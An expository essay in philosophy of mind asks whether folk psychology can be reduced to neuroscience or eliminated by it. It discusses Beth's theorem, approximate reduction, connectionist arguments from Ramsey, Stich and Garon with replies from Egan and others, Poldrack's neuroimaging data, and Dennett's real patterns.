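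An example from ten Cate and Comer illustrates these terms. In their theory, "taller than" puts people in order, exactly one of them is the tallest, and nobody is taller than the tallest. Who is taller than whom determines who is tallest, so the theory implicitly defines "tallest" in terms of "taller than". "Tallest" also has an explicit definition, since a person is tallest if and only if nobody is taller. But "taller than" is not definable in terms of "tallest", because if Anna is the tallest of three people, either of the other two could be the taller.

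Suppose a first-order theory implied that two people in the same neural condition always have the same beliefs, in the strict sense that fixing what the neural terms apply to also fixes what "believes" applies to. By Beth's theorem, a formula in neural terms would then give a necessary and sufficient condition for having a given belief, so this kind of supervenience would entail reduction.

A physicalist can answer that supervenience is a claim about possible worlds, and that first-order theories may be unable to express it. Suppose the red and blue patterns begin an endless series, and that each pattern in the series, and nothing outside it, is sufficient for thinking that someone is knocking. The neural facts then fix who has the belief. But the belief has infinitely many possible realisers, and Kim quotes an argument that such a property can't reduce to a basic physical property. A first-order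 sentence is finite, so it can't list the whole series. A first-order theory can include a separate sentence for each pattern, stating that it is sufficient. But unless the patterns share some other feature that the theory can describe, it can't express the claim that only people in one of these patterns have the belief. The theory therefore allows for people like Carla, and Beth's theorem doesn't apply.

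This answer is less convincing for human beings, who may have a huge but finite number of relevant brain states. If so, a complete list of those states would exist in principle and could serve as a definition. Whether that definition would be a reduction depends again on whether one thinks a list can count as one. A definition with more clauses than anyone could read would not help a neuroscientist explain why Anna went to the door.

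### Incompatible theories that reduce

Incompatibility doesn't imply irreducibility either, at least if reductions can be approximate. Under the exact definitions, a theory can't both reduce to a consistent neuroscience and be incompatible with it, because N and B would then entail a contradiction. But scientists count some strictly false theories as reduced, such as Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate.

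Newton's theory implies that gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the earth's centre. If R is the earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, then at height h

g(h) = g(0) × (R / (R + h))²

At 100 metres, the fraction squared is about 0.99997, so gravity is about 0.003 per cent weaker than at the ground. The two theories therefore contradict each other. No linking statements are needed to show this, because both theories use the terms "acceleration" and "height".

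Galileo could not have detected the difference between his law and Newton's theory. Without air resistance, a ball dropped from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground. Newton's theory gives a time about 0.00006 seconds longer than Galileo's law does with the acceleration at the ground.

If we add to Newton's theory the false assumption that gravity is equally strong at every height, we can derive a law of constant acceleration. *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction* (Wright 2000) describes how a later group of reductionists turned deriving such corrected images of older theories into a general method.

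Whether a theory reduces and whether it is compatible with the other theory are therefore separate questions:

| | Compatible | Strictly incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduces, at least approximately** | The cooks' rule about baking soda, and chemistry | Galileo's law and Newton's theory; Kepler's laws and Newton's theory; Newton's mechanics and Einstein's |
| **Does not reduce** | Gresham's law and physics, if Fodor is right; Maxwell's electromagnetism and Einstein's mechanics | The phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's chemistry |

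Kepler's laws belong with Galileo's because Newton could derive them only by treating the planets' masses as tiny compared with the sun's. In fact the planets pull slightly on the sun and on one another, so their orbits are not exactly the ellipses Kepler described. The ideal gas law is hard to classify because, as Wright points out, it is not strictly true of any actual gas. It is therefore compatible with the theory of molecules only if we read it as a law about an idealised gas.

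An incompatibility doesn't always count against the theory that someone hoped to reduce. Some physicists tried to reduce Maxwell's electromagnetism to mechanics by relying on an ether. Einstein's account of space and time left no room for that ether, and physicists revised the mechanics rather than Maxwell's theory. N is true by stipulation, but the neuroscience of any particular year may be false.

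Kim expects beliefs and desires to reduce and to survive, so he would put folk psychology at the top left of the table. The revisionary materialism that the Churchlands came to prefer belongs at the top right, if the revised theory still resembles the original. Eliminativists put folk psychology at the bottom right. Fodor puts it at the bottom left, as does Kirk, if reduction means what Nagel meant by it. If folk psychology is irreducible, it belongs in the bottom row, but we still don't know in which column.

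The Churchlands' scale from light to phlogiston makes this harder to see because it has only one dimension. Wright complains that such a scale makes it hard to distinguish a rough reduction from an outright replacement. He also argues that the things a superseded theory describes may still exist. Falling bodies exist, for example, even though Galileo's law is false.

### Irreducibility as evidence

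Irreducibility could still be *evidence* that folk psychology is false. Churchland and Churchland point out that a reduction may be impossible because of "the old theory's radical falsity". This evidence is weaker the more likely it is that even a true folk psychology would be irreducible.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before considering reduction, we give folk psychology a 0.8 chance of being at least roughly true. Suppose also that it has a 0.95 chance of being irreducible if it is false, and a 0.6 chance if it is true.

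Imagine 1,000 cases in these proportions. Folk psychology is true in 800 of them, and in 480 of those it is irreducible. It is false in the other 200, and in 190 of those it is irreducible. When we learn that it is irreducible, only 480 + 190 = 670 cases remain. The chance that it is true is now

480 / 670 ≈ 0.72

so our confidence has dropped only slightly, from 0.8. But suppose a true folk psychology had only a 0.05 chance of being irreducible. Then the 800 cases contribute only 40, and the chance that it is true becomes

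40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 0.17

Two people could therefore agree that folk psychology is irreducible and on how plausible it was beforehand, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether it is true. With the other numbers fixed, irreducibility makes folk psychology more likely false than true only if a true folk psychology would have less than about a 0.24 chance of being irreducible.

The dispute then depends largely on multiple realisation. If Fodor is right that a neat match between the kinds of psychology and the kinds of neuroscience would be an enormous coincidence, we should expect even a true folk psychology to be irreducible, so its irreducibility is almost no evidence about whether it is true. The Churchlands think we have more reason to expect a reduction, or else an elimination, than people had for light or heat, because we already know in general terms that psychological phenomena arise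 from the evolution and development of organised matter. This is a good reason to think that the mind is physical, but a weaker reason to expect a derivation. We also know that coins and cheques consist of organised matter, but we don't expect physicists to derive Gresham's law.

The 0.95 is also questionable. A theory can be false, as Galileo's law is, and still reduce approximately, so the high figure is plausible only if "false" means badly false, as eliminativists suppose. If "false" also covered being moderately wrong, folk psychology would be less likely to be irreducible if false, and irreducibility would be weaker evidence against it.

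How we learn that folk psychology is irreducible also matters. The lack of a derivation from neuroscience so far is weak evidence against it. Churchland and Churchland say that physicists have reconstructed only the basics of chemistry from quantum physics and will probably never finish, because there are endlessly many compounds and the calculations are too hard. Folk psychology could likewise be true and reducible even if nobody could ever derive it. Suppose we start out 80% confident that folk psychology is true. If the lack of a derivation so far had a 99% chance given that it is true, and was certain given that it is false, our confidence would stay at about 80%.

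We would learn more from an argument that no derivation *exists*. But the usual argument is multiple realisation, which applies equally whether folk psychology is true or false, so someone who accepts irreducibility for this reason should hardly lower her confidence in folk psychology. Paul Churchland predicts irreducibility largely because of folk psychology's poor record, so his prediction adds little to the evidence that record already provides. An eliminativist could avoid estimating probabilities by finding a neural condition that beliefs require and that no brain is ever in.

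## What folk psychology claims about the inside of the head

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, propose a condition of this kind. They argue that people can have beliefs only if their minds are organised in a certain way, and that our minds are organised differently if one family of theories in cognitive science is correct. Folk psychology would then be incompatible with the true science of the mind, and eliminativists would no longer need to argue from the lack of a reduction.

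According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense requires three things of a belief:

- **It is semantically interpretable.** A belief has a content, and we generalise about people by the contents of their beliefs. For example, people who think that snow will delay the train, and then learn that it has snowed, usually conclude that the train will be late.
- **It is functionally discrete.** People can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
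- **It is causally active.** Beliefs produce other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

They call the combination propositional modularity. On this view, one state can be active while another is idle. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, believes she can do either at her office, and goes there. According to common sense, she may have gone only because she wanted to see the assistant, even if her wish to send the e-mails would otherwise have been enough to make her go.

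We also assume that there is normally a fact about which beliefs a person used in reaching a conclusion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

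Most models of memory before the late 1980s met all three requirements. In one type, the semantic network, each remembered proposition is a separate node with labelled links to concepts. Deleting the node for "cats have paws" removes that memory and leaves the others intact. A search of the network may also finish without activating that node.

### Two small networks

Connectionist models work differently. They consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. In a typical model, a unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results to a fixed number of its own, called its bias, and converts the total into an activation between 0 and 1:

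activation = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A training procedure called back propagation adjusts the weights and biases, a little at a time, to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network of this kind, Network A, with 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 73 adjustable numbers (68 weights and five biases). They coded each proposition as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on 16 propositions, ten true and six false (such as "Fish have legs"), until its output was above 0.9 for every true one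 and below 0.1 for every false one. Its output was also correct for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

Network A has therefore stored the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues argue that no part of it stores that proposition in particular. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them helps encode many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in a given answer.

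Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding this proposition would add one node. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues say that none of these differences can be identified as the added proposition.

They also argue that networks trained on slightly different sets of propositions may all store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that a connectionist theory could describe. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, but in connectionist terms their networks are only "a chaotically disjunctive set". This way of putting the point came from Fodor and, like his argument about money, it shows at most that belief is irreducible to connectionist theory. The case for incompatibility has to rest on the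 claim that nothing in the networks is separable in the way beliefs are.

### What the networks would prove, and on what condition

The conclusion is conditional. If models of a certain kind give the best account of human belief and memory, then propositional attitudes, like phlogiston, do not exist. The models must have three features:

1. They spread information widely over their weights and biases.
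2. Their individual hidden units do not stand for anything in particular.
3. They are rivals to other psychological theories, and not descriptions of how the brain carries out what those theories describe.

The last feature is essential because, without it, a network might merely implement a semantic network, as a computer's circuits implement a word processor. There could then still be discrete beliefs at the psychological level.

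In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether such models were correct. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that the models are wrong. So although the networks are toys, and Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once while a network would need extensive retraining, these facts are not objections to the conditional. Ramsey and colleagues add that if the models are wrong, the conditional is still true, because a conditional with a false antecedent counts as true. That is correct as logic, but we learn nothing about beliefs from a conditional that is true only for that reason.

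Stich later restated the thesis as the claim that these models are incompatible with the common-sense conception of the propositional attitudes. Concluding that there are no beliefs takes a further step, since a conception can be wrong about things that exist. Ramsey and colleagues accept this, and say that we have to judge whether the things in the new theory are "deeply and fundamentally different" from those in the old one, since no general rule settles the matter. The philosopher William Lycan would give up large parts of what common sense says about belief and still hold that the word "belief" refers to some information-bearing state. Ramsey and colleagues object that phlogiston would also exist by a standard this generous, and would be oxygen.

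### Whether the beliefs are hidden in the network

Some critics suspect that the networks contain discrete beliefs that are hard to see. A computer may store one sentence of a document in scattered places in its memory, yet anyone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their networks might have a hidden code of this sort, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they think the critics must show that such a code is likely.

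The published coding partly supports the critics. The ninth and tenth digits are 1 for "Fish have eggs" and 0 for all the other propositions in the set, and an input of 0 adds nothing to a unit's total. Someone could therefore change the weights on the connections from those two input units until Network B answered "false" to "Fish have eggs", without changing its answers to the other 16. Network B can lose a single proposition in this way, but this depends on how "eggs" happens to be coded. The same change would affect the network's answer to "Dogs have eggs", and no other proposition in the set has an input unit to itself.

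Others suggest identifying the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that proposition. But the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, and people can hold a belief for years, usually without thinking about it. The belief might instead be the network's lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions are inseparable because they all depend on the same weights, so we could not say that one disposition led Clouseau to his conclusion while another did nothing.

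### Egan: a spread-out cause is still a cause

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) agrees that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour and accepts the three requirements, with a small correction. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something, so he can't lose just one belief. But she denies that whatever *realises* a belief must also be discrete.

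No separate part of the network stores the representation of a proposition, and Ramsey and colleagues infer from this that the representation does nothing in the network. Egan objects that they give no argument for this inference. Something can be spread over a whole system and still have effects of its own. In a recording of three tuning forks sounding together, for example, each moment depends on all three, but each fork still contributes its own tone, which an engineer can filter out. Egan cites Forster and Saidel, who describe a simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. A network can therefore be distributed without being inseparable, so whether a particular network is inseparable has to be checked.

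Egan also argues that a belief could be a cause even if the structure that realises it had no place in the laws of connectionist theory. She compares such a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists call the gene the cause of the disease, but she thinks the structure that realises it probably has no special importance in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because biochemists can trace the disease to a change in a single amino acid of haemoglobin. Debased coins are a better one, since they may drive good coins out of circulation even though physicists have no use for the category.

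She calls her own view minimalism. On this view, folk psychology describes beliefs as inner states with contents and with typical causes and effects, and makes no claim about what realises them. Her evidence is that children can attribute beliefs and desires competently by the age of six or seven, and nothing suggests they have any view about how the mind is built. Adults also agree remarkably well about who believes what, although few know what beliefs are made of.

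This evidence shows that people have no opinions about the mind's architecture, but what they say could still have implications for it. A child who says that her class has twice as many boys as girls implies that the number of children is divisible by three, though she has probably never considered this. In the same way, "Alice went to see her assistant, and not to send e-mails" could imply something about Alice's brain that nobody who says it has thought of.

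The statement about why Alice went does seem to imply something about what happened in her head. We can't explain what makes it true by asking what she would have done without her wish to see the assistant, because she would have gone anyway to send her e-mails. Since her behaviour would have been the same, the difference between a wish that moved her and one that didn't has to lie in the process that led to the behaviour. If her brain went through the same process whichever wish moved her, common sense would be wrong to distinguish the two cases.

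This requirement is weaker than the one Ramsey and colleagues impose. The two wishes need not be stored separately, as long as something in the process differs. Network A always goes through the same steps when given the same input, so its process can't differ in this way. In a brain that takes time over a decision, the steps could vary considerably. For instance, Alice might think about her assistant on one day and her e-mails on another.

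Egan also uses minimalism against an eliminativist argument by the philosopher Martin Davies. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried, and Davies thinks that common sense attributes both inferences to one mastery of the concept of a bachelor. He takes this to require a single inner state behind every such inference. Distributed networks usually have no such state. In one network, the activity that represents coffee in a cup only resembles the activity that represents coffee in a jar. Egan replies that common sense attributes the mastery and leaves its mechanism to scientists. This reply is more convincing than the one about Alice, because everyday explanations seldom depend on whether two inferences use the same mechanism.

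### Horgan and Woodward: beliefs without matching neural kinds

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, argue that Churchland and Stich hold an "implausibly stringent" view of how well folk psychology must fit with other sciences. They divide folk psychology into general principles, such as one linking wanting p to doing q, and the claim that people have the beliefs and desires we attribute to them. The principles are conditionals, so they could all be trivially true even if nobody believed anything. Eliminativists therefore have to refute the claim that people have these beliefs and desires.

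Horgan and Woodward accept that folk psychology will probably not reduce to neuroscience, even for humans alone. But they appeal to Davidson's view of mental events, which does not require a reduction. On this view, Anna's belief that someone was knocking could be an event in her brain, with the effects that common sense attributes to it, even if the same belief in her neighbour was a very different brain event.

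This is a good answer to someone who argues from irreducibility, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from networks. Suppose each thing Network A has "learned" is identical with some state of the network. If the only candidate is the state of the whole network, they are all the same state, and one cannot be active while another is idle. So Davidson's view requires some separation between states inside each person, though the separation need not be the same in everyone.

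Kirk's idea of redescription does not require these identities. One arrangement of pixels can make it true both that a picture shows a cat and that it shows a sofa. Similarly, one state of a network might make it true that a person has many different beliefs. But anyone who accepts this view still has to find a difference in Alice's brain between acting on one wish and acting on the other.

Horgan and Woodward leave folk psychology open to refutation. They reject Daniel Dennett's view at the time, that beliefs are useful fictions, like the component forces engineers draw to calculate a total force. They object that a fiction can help us predict what someone will do but can't cause her to do it. They also point out that folk psychology has changed. People today readily explain one another's behavior by unconscious beliefs and motives, so they seem able to revise their ideas about the inside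 of the head without giving up the idea that people have beliefs.

### Jackson and Pettit: reasons to think the role is filled

A defender of folk psychology still needs positive reasons to think that people have the inner states it describes. Jackson and Pettit (*In defence of folk psychology*, 1990) grant that folk psychology could be radically mistaken about people, as it is about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires. However, they regard it as a purely functional theory, which requires only that a thing has states with the right causal roles. They think this makes our evidence that people satisfy it especially strong.

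The evidence comes largely from what people do. Suppose Anna hears of a gas leak. She opens the windows, doesn't light the stove and warns her neighbour. An hour later she hears that it was a false alarm, closes the windows and makes tea. This is easy to understand if the first message put her into a state that affected everything she did next, and the second message removed that state. If her actions had unrelated causes, it would be surprising that they all started and stopped together.

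Behaviour is evidence of these inner states but does not guarantee them. Blockhead, an imagined machine, behaves intelligently by looking up stored responses, without having such states. Jackson and Pettit's argument therefore relies on an inference to the best explanation, and findings about the brain could overturn that inference.

The Taj Mahal is an easy case because it does nothing that suggests it has beliefs. Network A is a harder case because its answers about dogs are correct. But it has no goals and does nothing with its answers. It can't use "Dogs have fleas" to decide whether to keep a dog off the sofa. So it fills little of the role of a believer, whether or not its parts are separable, and it is weak evidence about the inside of a system that does fill that role. A network that behaved as Anna did would need some state that the first message changed and that its later actions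 depended on. Researchers would need much more capable networks to find out whether such a state must also be discrete, and they have since looked for belief-like states inside language models.

### The price of claiming little

Claims about the inside of the head can be stronger or weaker, and the stronger ones explain more.

| What folk psychology claims | What it would explain | What would refute it |
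|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside; beliefs are only a device for prediction | Nothing about why people act as they do | Predictions that regularly fail |
| Inner states fill the causal roles of beliefs and desires | Why Anna opened the windows | No inner states with those roles |
| The states are also separable from one another | How Henry can forget one fact, and how Alice can act on one of two wishes | Storage in which nothing is separable |
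| The states are also sentences in a language of thought | How one concept can appear in many different thoughts | No sentence-like structures in the mind |

Weakening folk psychology's claims about the brain therefore leaves fewer discoveries that could refute it, but also makes it less informative about how the mind works. On Egan's view, common sense includes the claim that Henry can forget where the keys are and remember everything else, but it doesn't explain how this is possible. She would leave that explanation to cognitive scientists. This is reasonable, but it partly concedes Churchland's complaint that folk psychology is superficial.

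They can't avoid the risk altogether by treating beliefs merely as tools for prediction. Anna's neighbour says that she opened the windows *because* she thought there was a gas leak. If he is giving a cause, something in her has to play the part of that thought. In cases like Alice's, the process that produced the action must also differ depending on which wish caused it. Folk psychology must make at least these two claims about the brain to explain action in the way people use it to. Ramsey and colleagues have not shown that either claim is false of human beings.

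### A discovery that would refute folk psychology

Egan describes a discovery that would refute even her minimal version. Suppose neuroscientists found that we are all like the marionette in the objection to Kim, with Martians controlling our limbs and speech from a distance. Every skull would contain a receiver, and every movement would come from an outside signal. Nothing our eyes and ears pick up would have any effect, inside the head, on what we do next.

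Egan says that everyday explanations of behaviour would then be false, because people's actions would not come from their own beliefs and desires. She thinks courts already reason this way, since they would not convict someone of murder for a killing that a hypnotist made him commit. Horgan and Woodward would have to agree, because no event in Anna's brain would have the effects that common sense attributes to her beliefs. So would Jackson and Pettit, because nothing in her would fill the role of a belief, and Ramsey and colleagues, because she would have no causally active beliefs, discrete or otherwise. Anna would have gone to the door because a Martian wanted her to, though folk psychology might still be true of the Martians.

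Horgan and Woodward mention a less fantastic possibility, that a radical form of B. F. Skinner's behaviourism is the correct psychology. Suppose that opening the windows, leaving the stove unlit and warning the neighbour each depended on a separate pathway in Anna's brain that past rewards had strengthened, and that hearing about the gas leak produced no state that influenced all three. Horgan and Woodward would count this as a refutation of folk psychology. Egan could say that the three pathways together realise Anna's belief, but she would have to explain why pathways that never affect one another count as a single cause.

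## What it would mean for folk psychology to be true but marginal

Suppose nobody ever makes a discovery like these, and people really do act on beliefs and desires. Folk psychology would then be at least roughly true, but it might still be marginal. That word could mean any of four things:

- **Absent.** A mature science of behaviour does not mention beliefs or desires.
- **Provisional.** Beliefs explain what people do only until scientists find a better explanation.
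- **Lawless.** Beliefs and desires are kinds that support no laws.
- **Useless.** Folk psychology is of little help to anyone in daily life.

A theory can be marginal in one of these ways and not in another. Weeds are absent from botany, but gardeners have a use for the category. There may be no laws about jade, because it is two minerals, but archaeologists can still study the jade trade. Astrophysicists have good laws about the insides of distant stars, but almost no one else has a use for those laws. Solubility is provisional without being absent. People could once explain why sugar disappears in tea only by saying that it is soluble. Chemists now explain it by the structure of sugar, but they still use the word "soluble".

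Some truths are marginal in every way. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. There are truths about where this point is, but nobody needs them.

Folk psychology is plainly useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, many philosophers think moral, legal, educational and clinical practices depend on it. A court, for instance, has to decide whether a driver meant to hit someone. Even Paul Churchland grants that people predict one another's behavior well with it. The serious question is whether folk psychology is absent, provisional or lawless.

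### Quine's double standard

W. V. Quine thought that we can't do without mental talk in practice, but that it has no place in a strict account of what there is. He began with how we report speech. Suppose Anna calls out, "There's someone at the door!" Her neighbour can repeat her exact words, reporting a physical event as he might report a bird call. Or he can say that Anna said she had a visitor. Whether this report is accurate depends on why he is making it. It will do if he is explaining why she hung up the phone, but perhaps not if the police want to know whether she was expecting anyone.

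Quine thought that a speaker who makes such a report imagines himself in Anna's state of mind and says what would come naturally to him in that state. We do the same when we report beliefs, even those of mice, usually without any words to check the report against.

Quine's deeper reason was the indeterminacy of translation. He argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet give different English translations of the same sentence, one true and the other false. He held that nothing beyond those dispositions makes one manual right. If so, there is often no fact about exactly what the speakers believe.

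Quine agreed with the philosopher Franz Brentano that nobody can explain words like "believes" entirely in other terms. He concluded that a separate science of beliefs would be empty, though one could instead conclude that beliefs need such a science. He therefore proposed that we mention only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms when we describe the ultimate structure of reality or formulate the basic laws of a science. For everyday purposes, he thought we could go on talking about beliefs.

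Quine therefore leaves folk psychology out of science, but he does not consider it useless. It is less clear whether he thought it true. He gave simple belief reports a fairly definite meaning. "Anna thinks someone is there" could mean that Anna would, if asked, assent to a sentence she accepts in response to the same sights and sounds that lead us to accept "Someone is there". Such a report can be true, but scientists can do without it by describing her stimulation and her dispositions instead. For many other reports, Quine thought that even someone who knew all the circumstances might be unable to say whether they are true. So "true but marginal" describes his view of the simplest belief reports better than his view of the rest.

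Quine's strict standard also excludes less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes that he used "science" broadly and included psychology, economics and sociology. Economists explain prices partly by what buyers want and expect. Quine could allow this, because he thought scientists may use a dubious term casually as long as no crucial part of a theory depends on it. But in much of economics, crucial parts of the theory do depend on what people want and expect.

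More recently, the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko has argued that beliefs exist but are not real, and that our everyday understanding of them needs revision because it assumes they are real. A reply to him, *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, questions whether everyday talk of belief assumes this.

### Broca's area and language

Brain imaging gives a different reason to expect that scientists will abandon everyday mental categories. If those categories matched the way the brain divides its work, activity in a given area would be good evidence of a given mental process. When researchers see activity in an area that was active in earlier studies of reward, for example, they often infer that their own subjects found something rewarding. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference and measures its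 strength in one famous case.

The case is Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists have long associated with language. Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He marked out a cube 20 millimetres wide in this region and counted how many comparisons showed activity inside it:

| | Comparisons about language | Other comparisons |
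|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, a rate of 0.191, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, a rate of 0.085. Suppose that before looking at a scan we think it equally likely that a task involves language and that it doesn't. If the region is active, the probability that the task involves language becomes

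0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69

The odds have risen from even to about 2.3 to 1. By a common convention, evidence that multiplies the odds by less than 3 is weak. In the table, more than half of the comparisons in which the region was active (199 of 365) were not about language.

The result depends partly on the size of the region. Activity multiplied the odds by 4.5 with a cube 4 millimetres wide, but by only 1.7 with one 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack also suggests that networks of areas may be more closely tied to particular processes than single areas. On his numbers, activity in one large area is a poor sign of language, but some finer pattern of activity could still be a good one.

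The categories may also be at fault. The database sorted experiments under headings such as "attention", "memory" and "language", and Poldrack doubts that headings this coarse match the organisation of the mind. He proposes that researchers develop a more detailed *cognitive ontology*, a list of the mental processes that exist.

### New categories for the brain

Dewhurst's *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* describes several attempts to draw up such a list. Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who introduced the term in 2005, wanted a one-to-one match between functions and brain structures. They discussed an area towards the back of the brain, on the left, that is active when people read words, think about what animals look like, or recognise things by sight or touch. They suggested that its single function is "sensorimotor integration". Critics replied that this label is too broad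 to explain anything.

In 2010, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues tested five categories that psychologists already used to study how people control their thinking and behaviour: working memory, response selection, response inhibition, task switching and cognitive control. They compared imaging studies associated with each term to see whether the five went with different patterns of brain activity. Response selection had a distinct pattern, but they could not clearly distinguish working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control from one another, and the results for task switching were unclear. They tentatively suggested replacing the five categories with two or three, but acknowledged that their data were noisy.

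Michael Anderson gave up the idea that each brain area has one function. He describes each area by how much it contributes to many kinds of task, and compares this profile to a description of someone's personality. For example, one area might contribute a lot to inhibition and somewhat less to vision and motor learning. Nothing in such a profile resembles an everyday mental state.

This research is evidence that a mature neuroscience will lack some familiar categories, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs and desires. "Response inhibition" is a technical term, and none of these researchers looked for the belief that someone is knocking. They studied general capacities such as reading and remembering, whereas folk psychology explains what Anna does by her particular beliefs and desires. The brain could store a great many memories without having an area for memory in general.

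### Whether new scientific categories threaten the old ones

Dewhurst thinks that neuroscientists could revise their categories completely without giving anyone else a reason to revise folk psychology. He argues that such a revision would threaten folk psychology only if we took it to describe mechanisms in the head literally. He takes it to be about the behaviour of whole persons. On his view, saying that someone believes something means that she is likely to act as though it were true. Neuroscientists study the mechanisms that produce this behaviour, and their categories need not match those of folk psychology. Similarly, a weed would still be a weed if botanists moved it to a different family.

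He accepts that science can still influence everyday talk. Ideas about the unconscious spread into it from psychoanalysis in the twentieth century, and some people now blame a bad day on low serotonin. But he thinks that such changes happen through the culture, and that we don't have to make them because of any scientific finding.

Dewhurst goes further, claiming that folk psychology is in principle safe from scientific refutation as long as people go on behaving as they do. That is too strong if beliefs are causes. If Martians controlled people's limbs from a distance, those people might behave just as we do, but their beliefs wouldn't cause their behaviour. Quine's account of dispositions also suggests that we can't separate behaviour from mechanism so completely. He thought that when we call a lump of sugar soluble, we imply that it has some lasting structure that makes it dissolve, even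 if we don't know what the structure is. If having a belief is a disposition, then saying that Anna has a belief similarly implies that she has some lasting structure that makes her behave in certain ways.

A more modest version of Dewhurst's argument avoids these problems. Findings about brain areas would refute folk psychology only if beliefs required their own brain areas, and nobody has given a good reason to think they do. So scientists could merge the categories of working memory and cognitive control, and it would still be true that Anna went to the door because she thought someone was knocking.

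### Dennett's real patterns

Dewhurst relies on Dennett to explain how folk psychology can describe something real if it doesn't describe mechanisms. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a point, not a lump of matter, but physicists take it seriously because it is useful for describing real forces. *Real Patterns* explains what makes a pattern real.

Dennett uses a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes a series of black bars. A computer changes some of the dots at random. Sending an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits (binary digits), one for each dot. It usually takes fewer bits to say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then list the exceptions. He says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought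 of that description.

Information theory gives the size of the saving. If a proportion q of the dots are wrong, then even the most efficient list of exceptions needs, on average, this many bits for each dot:

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

With 1 per cent of the dots wrong, that comes to about 73 bits for the whole picture. With 25 per cent wrong, it is about 730, which is still a saving. With half of them wrong, it is 900, so there is no saving and no bars are left to describe. A pattern can therefore be real even though predictions based on it often fail. This matters for folk psychology because its generalisations hold only "other things equal".

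Dennett also puts the point in terms of betting. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern to bet on what comes next and accepts some errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but works harder, and Jones may earn as much by placing more bets. Both patterns are real, because people who bet on an illusion lose their money. Dennett remarks that astrologers have got rich only by selling their patterns to others, not by betting on them.

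His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world. But some patterns keep their form as they travel across the grid. Players call one of these a glider, and they can predict what it will do without working out every cell, provided nothing gets in its way.

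In principle, someone could build a computer out of such groups and program it to play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times, or by working out the best move for white, which would probably take a few minutes. The second method would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage the machine. Similarly, we can easily predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at her if we assume that she sees the brick and wants to avoid it, but we would have no hope of predicting this by following every signal from her eyes to her muscles.

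Dennett's answer to Churchland is that a complete neuroscience could predict some of what folk psychologists have to treat as noise, but if it takes far more work to use, people may have good reason to keep using folk psychology as well. Churchland is betting that neuroscientists will find a better pattern that is also practical, and Dennett thinks it's a poor bet.

Dennett's view also bears on whether folk psychology could explain anything if it had no laws. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by read English. Changing what the sign means will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. Dennett concludes that the meaning makes a causal difference, although nobody derives this regularity from a law. He thinks philosophers who require laws have taken too many of their examples from physics and chemistry.

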